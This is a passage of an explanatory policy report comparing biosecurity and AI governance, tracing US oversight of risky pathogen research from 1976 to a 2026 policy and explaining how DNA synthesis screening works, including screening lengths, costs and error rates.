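# When a risk area is mature enough for concrete policy asks: biosecurity and AI governance compared

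## What a policy ask contains

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous organisms and toxins from harming people, animals or plants, whether someone releases them on purpose or they escape from a laboratory by accident. AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People in both fields reach a point where they need to ask a government for something as well as describe a danger. Whether a field is ready for that step depends largely on whether its members can write down what they want in enough detail for an official to carry it out.

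A policy ask is a request that a named body adopt a stated rule, power or budget. Handbooks for campaigners define it similarly. *Reflection*, a training page from the Ontario Council for International Cooperation, reduces an ask to who has the power to make a change, what exactly they should do, and when.

A concern is weaker than a policy ask. "This could be misused" may be true and important, but it gives an official nothing to adopt. The oceanographer Scott Doney told COMPASS, an organisation that helps scientists talk to policymakers, that he sometimes only wants to raise awareness and has no specific ask. Since his listeners expect one anyway, he talks about funding for the federal science agencies. An agenda, such as "governments should regulate this", is more specific than a concern because it gives a direction, but it leaves open which government should act, what rule it should adopt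 and whom the rule would bind.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, contains a concern, an agenda and an ask. Section 3 states the concern, that better and cheaper gene synthesis may help bad actors make new pathogens, and the agenda, that the government needs to streamline its biosecurity authorities. This section is a "sense of Congress", which is not legally binding. Section 4 contains the ask, which would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to issue regulations for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

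### The things to be regulated

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. Their order carries the instructions that cells and many viruses use to make proteins. Other viruses use RNA, a close chemical relative, and the term "nucleic acids" covers both. Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine assembles, nucleotide by nucleotide, from a sequence in a computer file. Researchers usually send the file to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. A benchtop synthesizer makes it in the buyer's own laboratory.

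Most of this trade is harmless, and it supplies work on medicines, recycling, energy and new materials. The worry dates from 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus, which has a genome of only about 7,500 nucleotides. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, treat that experiment as the demonstration that gene synthesis could be used for harm as well as good. A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Synthesis screening means checking an order for such sequences, and checking the customer who placed it, before filling it.

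Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, overlaps with it because some of those properties could make a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists have modified pathogens for decades to learn how they work and to design vaccines, and *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) points out that the underlying science is the same whatever the intention.

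Dangerous gain-of-function research is hard to define. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines it as research that enhances a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous", which would be circular without the list of seven outcomes that accompanies it. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says these include spreading more easily, resisting treatment, infecting different hosts and bringing back an eradicated agent. The list alone did not settle whether designing such an organism on a computer counts. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it mostly does not, but that the ban applies once a researcher plans to make the organism.

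In AI governance, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though laws define the term differently. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions.

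Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is an amount of work, like the miles on a car's odometer. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second.

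Compute measures what went into a model, and two models with the same figure can differ considerably in ability. An evaluation measures the result through a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might score the model's answers to questions about laboratory methods, or count how often it helps with requests it should refuse. Red-teaming is a common type of evaluation in which testers deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. Biosecurity specialists also use the term for placing a fake order for dangerous DNA to see whether the seller catches it.

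### Eight parts

A complete ask has these parts:

- The path to harm is the chain of events that ends in injury, with the step at which the rule would break it.
- The covered party is the person or organisation on whom the rule places a duty.
- The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force, such as the length of a DNA order or the compute used in training.
- The duty is what the covered party must then do, or stop doing.
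- Verification is a check, by someone other than the covered party, that the covered party has met the duty.
- The consequence is what happens after a breach, for example a fine or the loss of a grant.
- The cost is the money, time and useful work that the rule would take up, and whose they are.
- The revision rule settles who may change the ask's numbers and lists, and how often they must look at them again.

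An ask for a budget fits the same list, with the agency that receives the money as the covered party.

The path to harm comes first because the other parts depend on it. Batalis breaks biological harm into steps: an idea, a research plan, funding, materials, laboratory work, release and spread. Chatbot safeguards act at the planning step, grant conditions act at the funding step, and DNA screening acts when someone tries to get materials. Batalis also separates deliberate misuse from laboratory accidents, since some safeguards help with only one. For example, a customer check may stop a terrorist but will do little about a leak from a respectable laboratory, whose scientists pass the check.

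The middle of the list follows an older idea from political science. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed that rules have a syntax. *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) illustrates this with a rule for wastewater plants: the owner of every existing plant must submit an operations and maintenance plan to the department within a year of the regulations taking effect, unless the plant has an exception, or else the department will suspend its licence. The owners are the covered party, submitting the plan is the duty, the one-year period and the exception determine when the duty applies, and the suspension is the consequence. In this grammar, a regulative statement needs only an actor, an action and a context. The "or else" is optional, so a rule can be well formed without a penalty.

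The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills, starts its *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) with the problem and how to solve it, then turns to whom the policy covers, who will administer it, what happens if someone disobeys, and how much lead time people need. The office also warns that legislation is sometimes the wrong tool, for reasons that include "the difficulty of stating a policy with enough specificity". People in a young field may be right about the danger and still not have a policy specific enough to draft.

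The trigger and the revision rule matter more when a technology changes quickly. RAND and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop in Paris in 2025, where about 25 experts discussed AI and biological risk. The participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to measurable indicators. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* records strong support for "if-then" frameworks, which tie a concrete trigger to a response agreed in advance. The participants also wanted governance that could change with the technology.

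Most people would agree with the statement "Companies should not be allowed to sell dangerous DNA to just anyone," but it doesn't specify which body would forbid the sales. The table compares this statement with the Cotton–Klobuchar bill.

| Part | The vague sentence | The Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A hint that some buyer would misuse the DNA | Bad actors make new pathogens from synthetic DNA; the check comes before they have it |
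| Covered party | "Companies" | Anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids, or sells the machines that make them, to people in the United States |
| Trigger | "Dangerous", with no definition | Sales to people in the United States, with orders checked against an official list of sequences of concern |
| Duty | Unclear: refuse, check or report? | Screen orders against the list and verify who the customers are and whether they are legitimate |
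| Verification | Missing | Audits, and red-teaming at random intervals |
| Consequence | Missing | Loss of certified status; damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |
| Cost | Missing | Faster review for established institutions and exemptions for harmless sequences, but no budget |
| Revision rule | Missing | The Secretary of Commerce reviews the regulations at least every two years |

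The bill is far more complete than the sentence, though it also has gaps. The Secretary would still have to write the list of sequences of concern, which is the hardest part scientifically. Delegating that job makes some sense, since a department can add a sequence faster than Congress can pass an amendment. More surprisingly, the bill contains no instruction on what a seller must do with an order that fails the check. The penalty clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. The House drafters explain that a command to an agency implicitly authorises unlimited spending on the task, but Congress would have to approve the funds separately.

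### Legal forms and their force

The same duty can bind everyone or no one, depending on the legal form in which a government adopts it.

Voluntary guidance sets out what officials regard as good practice, and ignoring it carries no legal penalty. The US health department's "recommended baseline standards" for DNA sellers are an example (HHS, 2023). Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct, but it puts careful sellers at a commercial disadvantage because they pay for checks that careless rivals skip.

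A condition on research funding binds whoever accepts the funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), only recommended that sellers screen their orders. But scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy from sellers who followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Sellers could still ignore the framework, but they would lose those customers.

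Funding conditions can carry heavy penalties. Grantees who breach the screening policy that replaced the framework in November 2026 can lose up to five years of federal funding. But the policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, a gap raised in the title of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The gap predates the policy. Of the federal oversight mechanisms for biological research that Batalis listed in 2024, only the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone holding certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register, applied regardless of who funded the work.

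An executive order is a written directive from the President. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that their legal effect varies with the circumstances. Orders mostly govern officials and agencies. They usually affect private people "only indirectly", according to a 1957 congressional staff study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). Presidents often use orders to tell agencies to attach conditions to their grants, so the two forms work together. A President can issue an order without waiting for Congress, but a later President can generally revoke it (Richards, 2021). The 2024 framework had been in place for about a year when a May 2025 order directed agencies to revise or replace it.

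A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a bill before it goes to the President, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. A statute can place duties directly on private companies and penalise those that don't comply, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. (In the European Union, a "regulation" is a law of this kind.) For these reasons, the organisers of a June 2026 open letter on DNA screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and leaders of DNA manufacturers, wanted legislation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter as a call for "legislative requirements".

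A measure's legal form doesn't determine whether it is binding, though. The House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* would become a statute if passed, but it deals with voluntary standards, which the committee advertises as biosecurity "without regulation". Someone who asks for "a law on DNA screening" could get that bill or the Cotton–Klobuchar one. Drafters mark the difference by using "shall" to create a duty and "may" to give permission.

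A field can also move through the forms over time. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces DNA screening from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action.

This report compares biosecurity with AI governance using four policy asks, two from each field. Oversight of dual-use research means that institutions and funders review risky experiments before they begin and withhold support from the worst. Synthesis screening means that sellers of synthetic DNA check each order and customer before filling the order. A compute threshold places legal duties on an AI developer once a model's training compute passes a stated number of FLOP. An evaluation mandate legally requires a developer to run evaluations, publish them or submit to them.

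## Oversight of dual-use research

Before institutions and funders can review risky experiments, someone has to decide which ones are risky, which has proved hard. US officials have issued seven definitions since 1976, several of them after a scare. The current one dates from July 2026.

### From a technique to a list of effects

The earliest trigger for oversight was a technique for splicing DNA from one organism into another, which biologists developed in the early 1970s. Some of them worried about what the resulting recombinant DNA might do outside the laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could restart under containment that matched its estimated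 risk, but that a few kinds of experiment were too dangerous to do in the laboratories of the day. The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents and not misuse.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these conclusions into guidelines in 1976. They apply to work with recombinant DNA at institutions that take NIH money. A biosafety committee at the institution reviews the experiment, and NIH is also involved in the riskiest cases. The review usually leads to a required level of containment. An institution that ignores the guidelines can lose its grants.

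That trigger has lasted, with amendments, for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement in August 2026 that would cover all biohazards. NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules lists toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), and unmodified germs that cause human disease among the additions. A technique is a convenient trigger because scientists always know whether they are using it, but it is a poor guide to danger. Most recombinant DNA work is harmless, and people can make a pathogen more dangerous without these techniques.

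*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven classes of "experiments of concern", defined by their effects. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent (more able to cause severe disease), make it spread more easily, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee recommended that local biosafety committees review such experiments first and that a national board advise on the hard ones. Its proposal included no penalties and relied mostly on scientists governing themselves. The government created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but adopted no general rule on such experiments for another eight years.

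### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. The teams wanted to know whether nature could produce such a virus. Critics feared that the modified viruses would leak from a laboratory or that someone would copy the work.

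The NSABB saw the research only when the papers were heading for publication, too late to consider whether the work should be done at all. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out key details. It reversed that recommendation in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers were published in full. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused this kind of work. The pause lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

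The government issued its first general policy at the end of March 2012. A project needed review if it involved one of 15 named agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, and could be expected to produce one of seven effects, which closely resembled the Fink committee's classes. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to do serious harm. At first, the federal funding agencies did all this by going through their own portfolios. A companion policy of 2014 made scientists and a committee at their own institution responsible for identifying such work. If a project met the definition, the institution and the funder agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment or how the team communicated its results. The funder could also refuse or withdraw the money.

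*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes two accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead, and potentially exposed many workers. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of viable smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved the bird flu studies, but in October the White House took the blunter step of pausing funding for research that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

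The funding agencies decided which projects met that description. The pause initially applied to 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That more than a third were exempted suggests that the criteria were crude, even though they covered only three kinds of virus.

### A review that saw three proposals

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework known as P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). The framework had no list of agents. According to GAO, it defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be highly transmissible, capable of uncontrollable spread among people, and highly virulent. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced,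 however dangerous they were.

The funding agency, usually NIH, had to identify any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and refer it to a group of reviewers at HHS, who weighed the risks and benefits. Their recommendation was not binding, so the agency still decided whether to fund the research.

By January 2023 HHS had reviewed only three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO's auditors looked at the paperwork for two awards that involved making pathogens more transmissible. Three proposals in five years could mean that this research is rare or that agencies failed to refer most of it. GAO could not rule out the second possibility because HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two agency officials could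 therefore disagree about whether to refer the same proposal, and HHS could not tell how many it should have received.

The NSABB thought the definition itself was too narrow. Requiring a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent could exclude a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which spreads very easily but kills a small share of the people it infects. The board wanted the definition to include pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

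GAO had recommended that HHS define its key term and tell the public more about who did the reviews and how. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS had implemented neither recommendation as of December 2025. This was unusual, since HHS and other departments had implemented 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over the previous decade.

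### The 2024 policy and the order that stopped it

In May 2024 the White House released a policy that tried to combine the two approaches. Category 1 kept the lists of agents and effects, adding many more agents and increasing the number of effects from seven to nine. Category 2 covered experiments that scientists could reasonably anticipate would produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever agent they started with. It also lowered the severity threshold from "highly virulent" to moderate or severe disease. Scientists would assess their own projects, a committee at their institution would check the assessments, and the funding agency would decide. Category 2 projects also needed department-level review.

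Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would put more studies through special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before that had alarmed many scientists. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long criticised the government for doing too little, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. The policy also barred federal money for research in either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025).

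The 2024 policy gave institutions a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes and suspended federal funding for it in the meantime, and funding agencies had to identify the affected projects. The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not say whether the older policies, which the 2024 policy was meant to replace, still applied to the research it covered.

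NIH suspended funding for the projects it identified in June 2025. The Chinese news site Huxiu puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). That is more than twice as many as the 2014 pause affected, and more than ten times as many as were reviewed under P3CO in its first five years.

### The rule in force in December 2026

Replacing the 2024 policy took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government policy of 20 July 2026 formally replaces it, along with the oversight described in the documents of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012, and the main difference in the definition is that it no longer includes a list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the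 potential consequences of the research. A "biological agent" is now any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or spoil food, water or equipment. Toxins of biological origin also count.

The ban covers research that seeks one of the outcomes, achieves it or carries a substantial risk of it, and that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Research that merely could produce one of the outcomes, with the same consequences, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can get federal money only after a review confirms that it falls outside the ban.

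The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits, and later write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the ban. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. It may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the policy doesn't apply to them, a form of verification that P3CO lacked.

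A scientist whose work may have unexpectedly produced a result covered by the policy must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones. Institutions must also accept that their compliance is material to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

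Probably little of this was running by December 2026. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, so the guidance was due in mid-November. (The policy's opening section allows 180 days for guidance, and this inconsistency seems not to have been fixed.) In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and showed no NIH guidance for it. In July, NIH had told institutions in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged would stay paused until that guidance existed. Some laboratories have therefore apparently waited about a year and a half to learn whether their work is allowed.

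### One project under eight definitions

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant finds a new respiratory virus in wild animals. It is not an influenza virus or a relative of SARS or MERS, it is not on any official list, and nobody has seen it infect a person. The team wants to use genetic engineering to learn whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals. They expect most of the altered viruses to be less fit than the original, but they do not know how ill any of them would make a person.

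| Definition | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines after Asilomar (1976) | Yes, for safety only | The team uses recombinant DNA, so a committee sets the containment. Misuse of the results doesn't come into it |
| Fink report (2004) | Yes, on paper | Easier spread and new hosts are both on the list of effects, but the report bound no one |
| First federal policy (2012) | No | The virus is not one of the 15 agents |
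| Funding pause (2014) | No | The pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| P3CO (2017) | Probably not | Someone would have to predict a virus that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people |
| Two-category policy (2024) | Possibly, in Category 2 | Any starting pathogen counts and moderate disease is enough, but the severity is still a guess |
| Executive Order 14292 (2025) | Yes, most likely | The aim matches the listed outcomes, so funding stops |
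| Policy for stopping high-risk research (2026) | Yes | At least a review, and a ban if officials decide that the team "seeks" a more transmissible virus with serious consequences |

If the laboratory had been working on H5N1, the answers for 2012 and 2014 would both be yes. Those rules were good at catching the kind of experiment that had caused the most recent controversy, but the 15 agents listed in 2012 included no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people less than a decade earlier.

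A list is still easy to apply. A scientist can check it in a minute, an inspector will get the same answer, and nobody has to predict anything. But it can only contain hazards that somebody has already thought of, and adding to it can be hard. GAO reports that officials hesitated to add the COVID-19 virus to the Federal Select Agent Program's list of dangerous pathogens, because every hospital and testing laboratory that handled it would then have faced extra reports and inspections during the pandemic. By law, HHS could waive those requirements for no more than 60 days. Officials therefore had to either risk obstructing the public health response or leave risky research on a known pandemic virus outside the programme.

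Because the 2026 policy defines the research it covers by result, it can include hazards that don't exist yet and so could never appear on a list of agents. For example, it names the creation of mirror organisms as a harmful outcome. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, and some scientists fear that they could threaten nearly all other living things.

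Such a definition is weak because it depends on a forecast that often only the experiment itself can test. The 2026 policy partly answers GAO's complaint about "reasonably anticipated". Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely do not count. The policy gives no number, however, and a scientist applying for funding might reasonably call a 1% chance highly unlikely. If a government funded a hundred independent projects, each with a 1% chance of producing a dangerous result, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

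Under every version of the policy since 2014, the scientist or the funding agency makes the initial forecast, and both generally want the research to happen. The penalties in the 2026 policy encourage caution, perhaps too much of it, since a scientist can lose five years of funding for failing to recognise a result that nobody predicted. A cautious applicant will report almost everything or choose another subject.

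A combined rule, like the one of 2024, seems the most sensible of the designs so far, because the list settles the familiar cases cheaply and leaves the forecast for the unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows how it would have worked in practice. (Regulators of AI models face a similar choice over compute thresholds.)

### The scientists' objections

Even supporters of tighter rules have found the recent wording hard to interpret. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts called the May 2025 executive order vague and too broad, while Lipsitch welcomed it cautiously. He was less comfortable with the policy that followed, saying in a story excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

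The text supports him. It defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" or effects, which mostly restates the term, and its examples range from overwhelmed hospitals to losses in tourism, hunting and fishing. Scientists must consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm, but doesn't explain how this fits with a flat ban. An official could therefore use the footnote to approve a good deal of research, or ignore it and apply the ban strictly.

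Other critics think the policy restricts the wrong research. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is odd that it accounts for half of the suspended projects. Huxiu reports that the government also stopped some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall argued that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

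Officials reply that the ban is meant to be narrow. In its summary of the policy, the U.S. Government says the ban replaces several "complex and subjective" standards with a single clear one, and is not meant to impede basic or applied research or to prohibit vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Agencies can also request a review within 30 days in a public health emergency or when national security requires it. These assurances are weaker because the agencies have not yet written guidance that puts them into practice.

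The system also has an older defence, from people who preferred its earlier form. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that each policy had answered the threat of its time but had taken years of consultation, and that the result was arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. This is fair to how the policies were drafted, but harder to reconcile with GAO's finding that the department running the reviews had never settled what the trigger for review meant.

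How much harm a chill would do depends on the value of the research, and the evidence for that value is thin. In 2023 GAO credited this type of research with contributing to influenza vaccines. In 2026 it reported broad agreement that the research carries safety and security risks, but no agreement on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. GAO's literature search for that report found only 11 relevant publications, seven of them commentaries. The chill itself is also hard to measure, because there is no record of the proposals that scientists decided not to write, only of the projects that were suspended.

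### Research without federal money

These rules all work mainly through grants, so none of the seven official ones would stop a company without federal funding from taking up the animal virus project. The Federal Select Agent Program would not stop the company either, because the virus is not on its list.

The 2026 policy extends the funding condition about as far as it can go. A university that takes federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field against the definitions, including work funded by a foundation or company, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. The funding ban does not apply to the privately funded ones, though, and the policy only strongly encourages the university to stop them. Institutions with no federal funding get similar encouragement, with a warning that ignoring it may affect their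 later eligibility for grants and contracts, but this is little deterrent to a company that never intends to apply.

According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would need "additional statutory action", and the policy assigns the question of private work to a working group. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a pending bill on pathogen research that a committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. But as GAO describes the proposal, the board would approve federal funding for high-risk research, so it would not oversee privately funded laboratories.

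## How DNA synthesis screening works

Every order for synthetic DNA gives the seller an exact sequence, a customer's name and a delivery address. Screening therefore relies on firmer facts than oversight of dual-use research, which depends on forecasts about experiments that nobody has done yet.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,200 nucleotides. The supplier's software cuts the sequence into short overlapping windows and compares each with a database of sequences of concern. A July 2026 review, *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, explains that suppliers compare both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, and several triplets can specify the same amino acid, so different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

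Most screening tools check whether ordered DNA resembles known sequences. Under the US health department's 2023 guidance, a stretch of ordered DNA was a sequence of concern if its closest known match came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the same sequence also occurred in something unregulated. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a broader definition that covers any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is on a list. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to apply because biologists don't know what many sequences do.

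SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, looks for exact matches instead. Its database contains short sequences from controlled organisms and variants that would probably still work, but excludes any that also occur in harmless organisms (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*). The system encrypts both the order and the database, so the supplier doesn't have to reveal a customer's trade secrets and the foundation doesn't have to reveal its list.

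A match flags the order for review by a specialist. Many flagged orders turn out to be harmless. For example, biotechnologists routinely use a piece of DNA from cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, to switch other genes on, and an order containing it can be flagged.

If the concern remains, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. Staff may look at the customer's publications, employer and stated purpose, and check sanctions lists. Some suppliers contact the biosafety office at the customer's institution. A laboratory working on a vaccine against the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, for example, would have a good reason to order parts of it. SecureDNA lets a biosafety officer approve such work in advance, so the laboratory's later orders go through automatically.

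The supplier then fills the order or refuses it. According to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 US framework also told suppliers to report potentially illegitimate orders and keep records. A customer who is refused but not reported can try another supplier, and records could help investigators trace the DNA after an attack.

### Why the check happens here

A chokepoint is a step that most routes to harm pass through and that relatively few organisations control. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the fullest recent case for treating DNA synthesis as one. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that its writers and their research partners compared more than 200 places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA synthesis.

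They give three reasons. First, almost anyone engineering a pandemic pathogen would need synthetic DNA, whereas someone denied a specialised laboratory animal could switch to a pathogen that doesn't require it. Second, an order for DNA reveals more about a buyer's intentions than an order for petri dishes. Third, gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so there are only about 200 suppliers worldwide, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

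The price of DNA no longer deters many people. According to IFP, the material for the 2002 poliovirus experiment cost $300,000 at the time and would now cost less than $1,000. However, nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Screening mainly targets individuals and small groups. It would do little to stop governments, which can make their own DNA.

### How short a fragment to check

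Every screening rule needs a minimum length, below which suppliers may ignore a match. US guidance long used 200 nucleotides, and the November 2026 policy sets the minimum at 50.

A shorter minimum length for screening catches more, because biologists can join small pieces into large ones. But a short piece carries less information about where it came from, mainly because a dangerous bacterium and its harmless cousins inherited many of the same stretches from shared ancestors. Coincidence is a smaller problem, since there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 nucleotides. Tools that search for similar sequences also accept imperfect matches, which become more frequent as the screened length shrinks.

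*A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) reports that reducing the screening length from 200 nucleotides to 50 adds about two percentage points to the share of sequences that a tool flags. Suppliers of whole genes may be able to absorb the extra review, because genes sell for about $0.23 per nucleotide pair, or $230 for a gene of 1,000 pairs. But suppliers also sell short fragments in pools of 600,000 or more, at less than $0.0006 per nucleotide, so a fragment of 50 nucleotides brings in less than three cents. Flagging an extra two per cent of a pool of 600,000 would produce 12,000 more flags, which would take a specialist 200 hours to review at one minute each.

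Gemler and colleagues want suppliers to judge a pool of DNA fragments as a whole. A thousand fragments that match the COVID-19 virus could be for a harmless study of one gene or an attempt to build the entire virus. Software can tell these apart by measuring how much of the genome the order covers, so nobody has to review every flagged fragment.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks even a 50-nucleotide limit leaves a gap, because a would-be terrorist could still use fragments the rule doesn't cover, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in Science. Part of his answer is SecureDNA, a system he helped develop that screens down to 30 nucleotides. Baum and colleagues argue that exact matching avoids most of the extra false alarms at that length. It can also spot related fragments ordered from different suppliers,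 but only if most suppliers join the same system. IFP adds that up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make genes, so a rule that covers short fragments would apply to many more companies.

### What the error rates mean in practice

A screening tool can err by flagging a harmless order (a false positive) or missing a dangerous one (a false negative). Because very few customers are malicious, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

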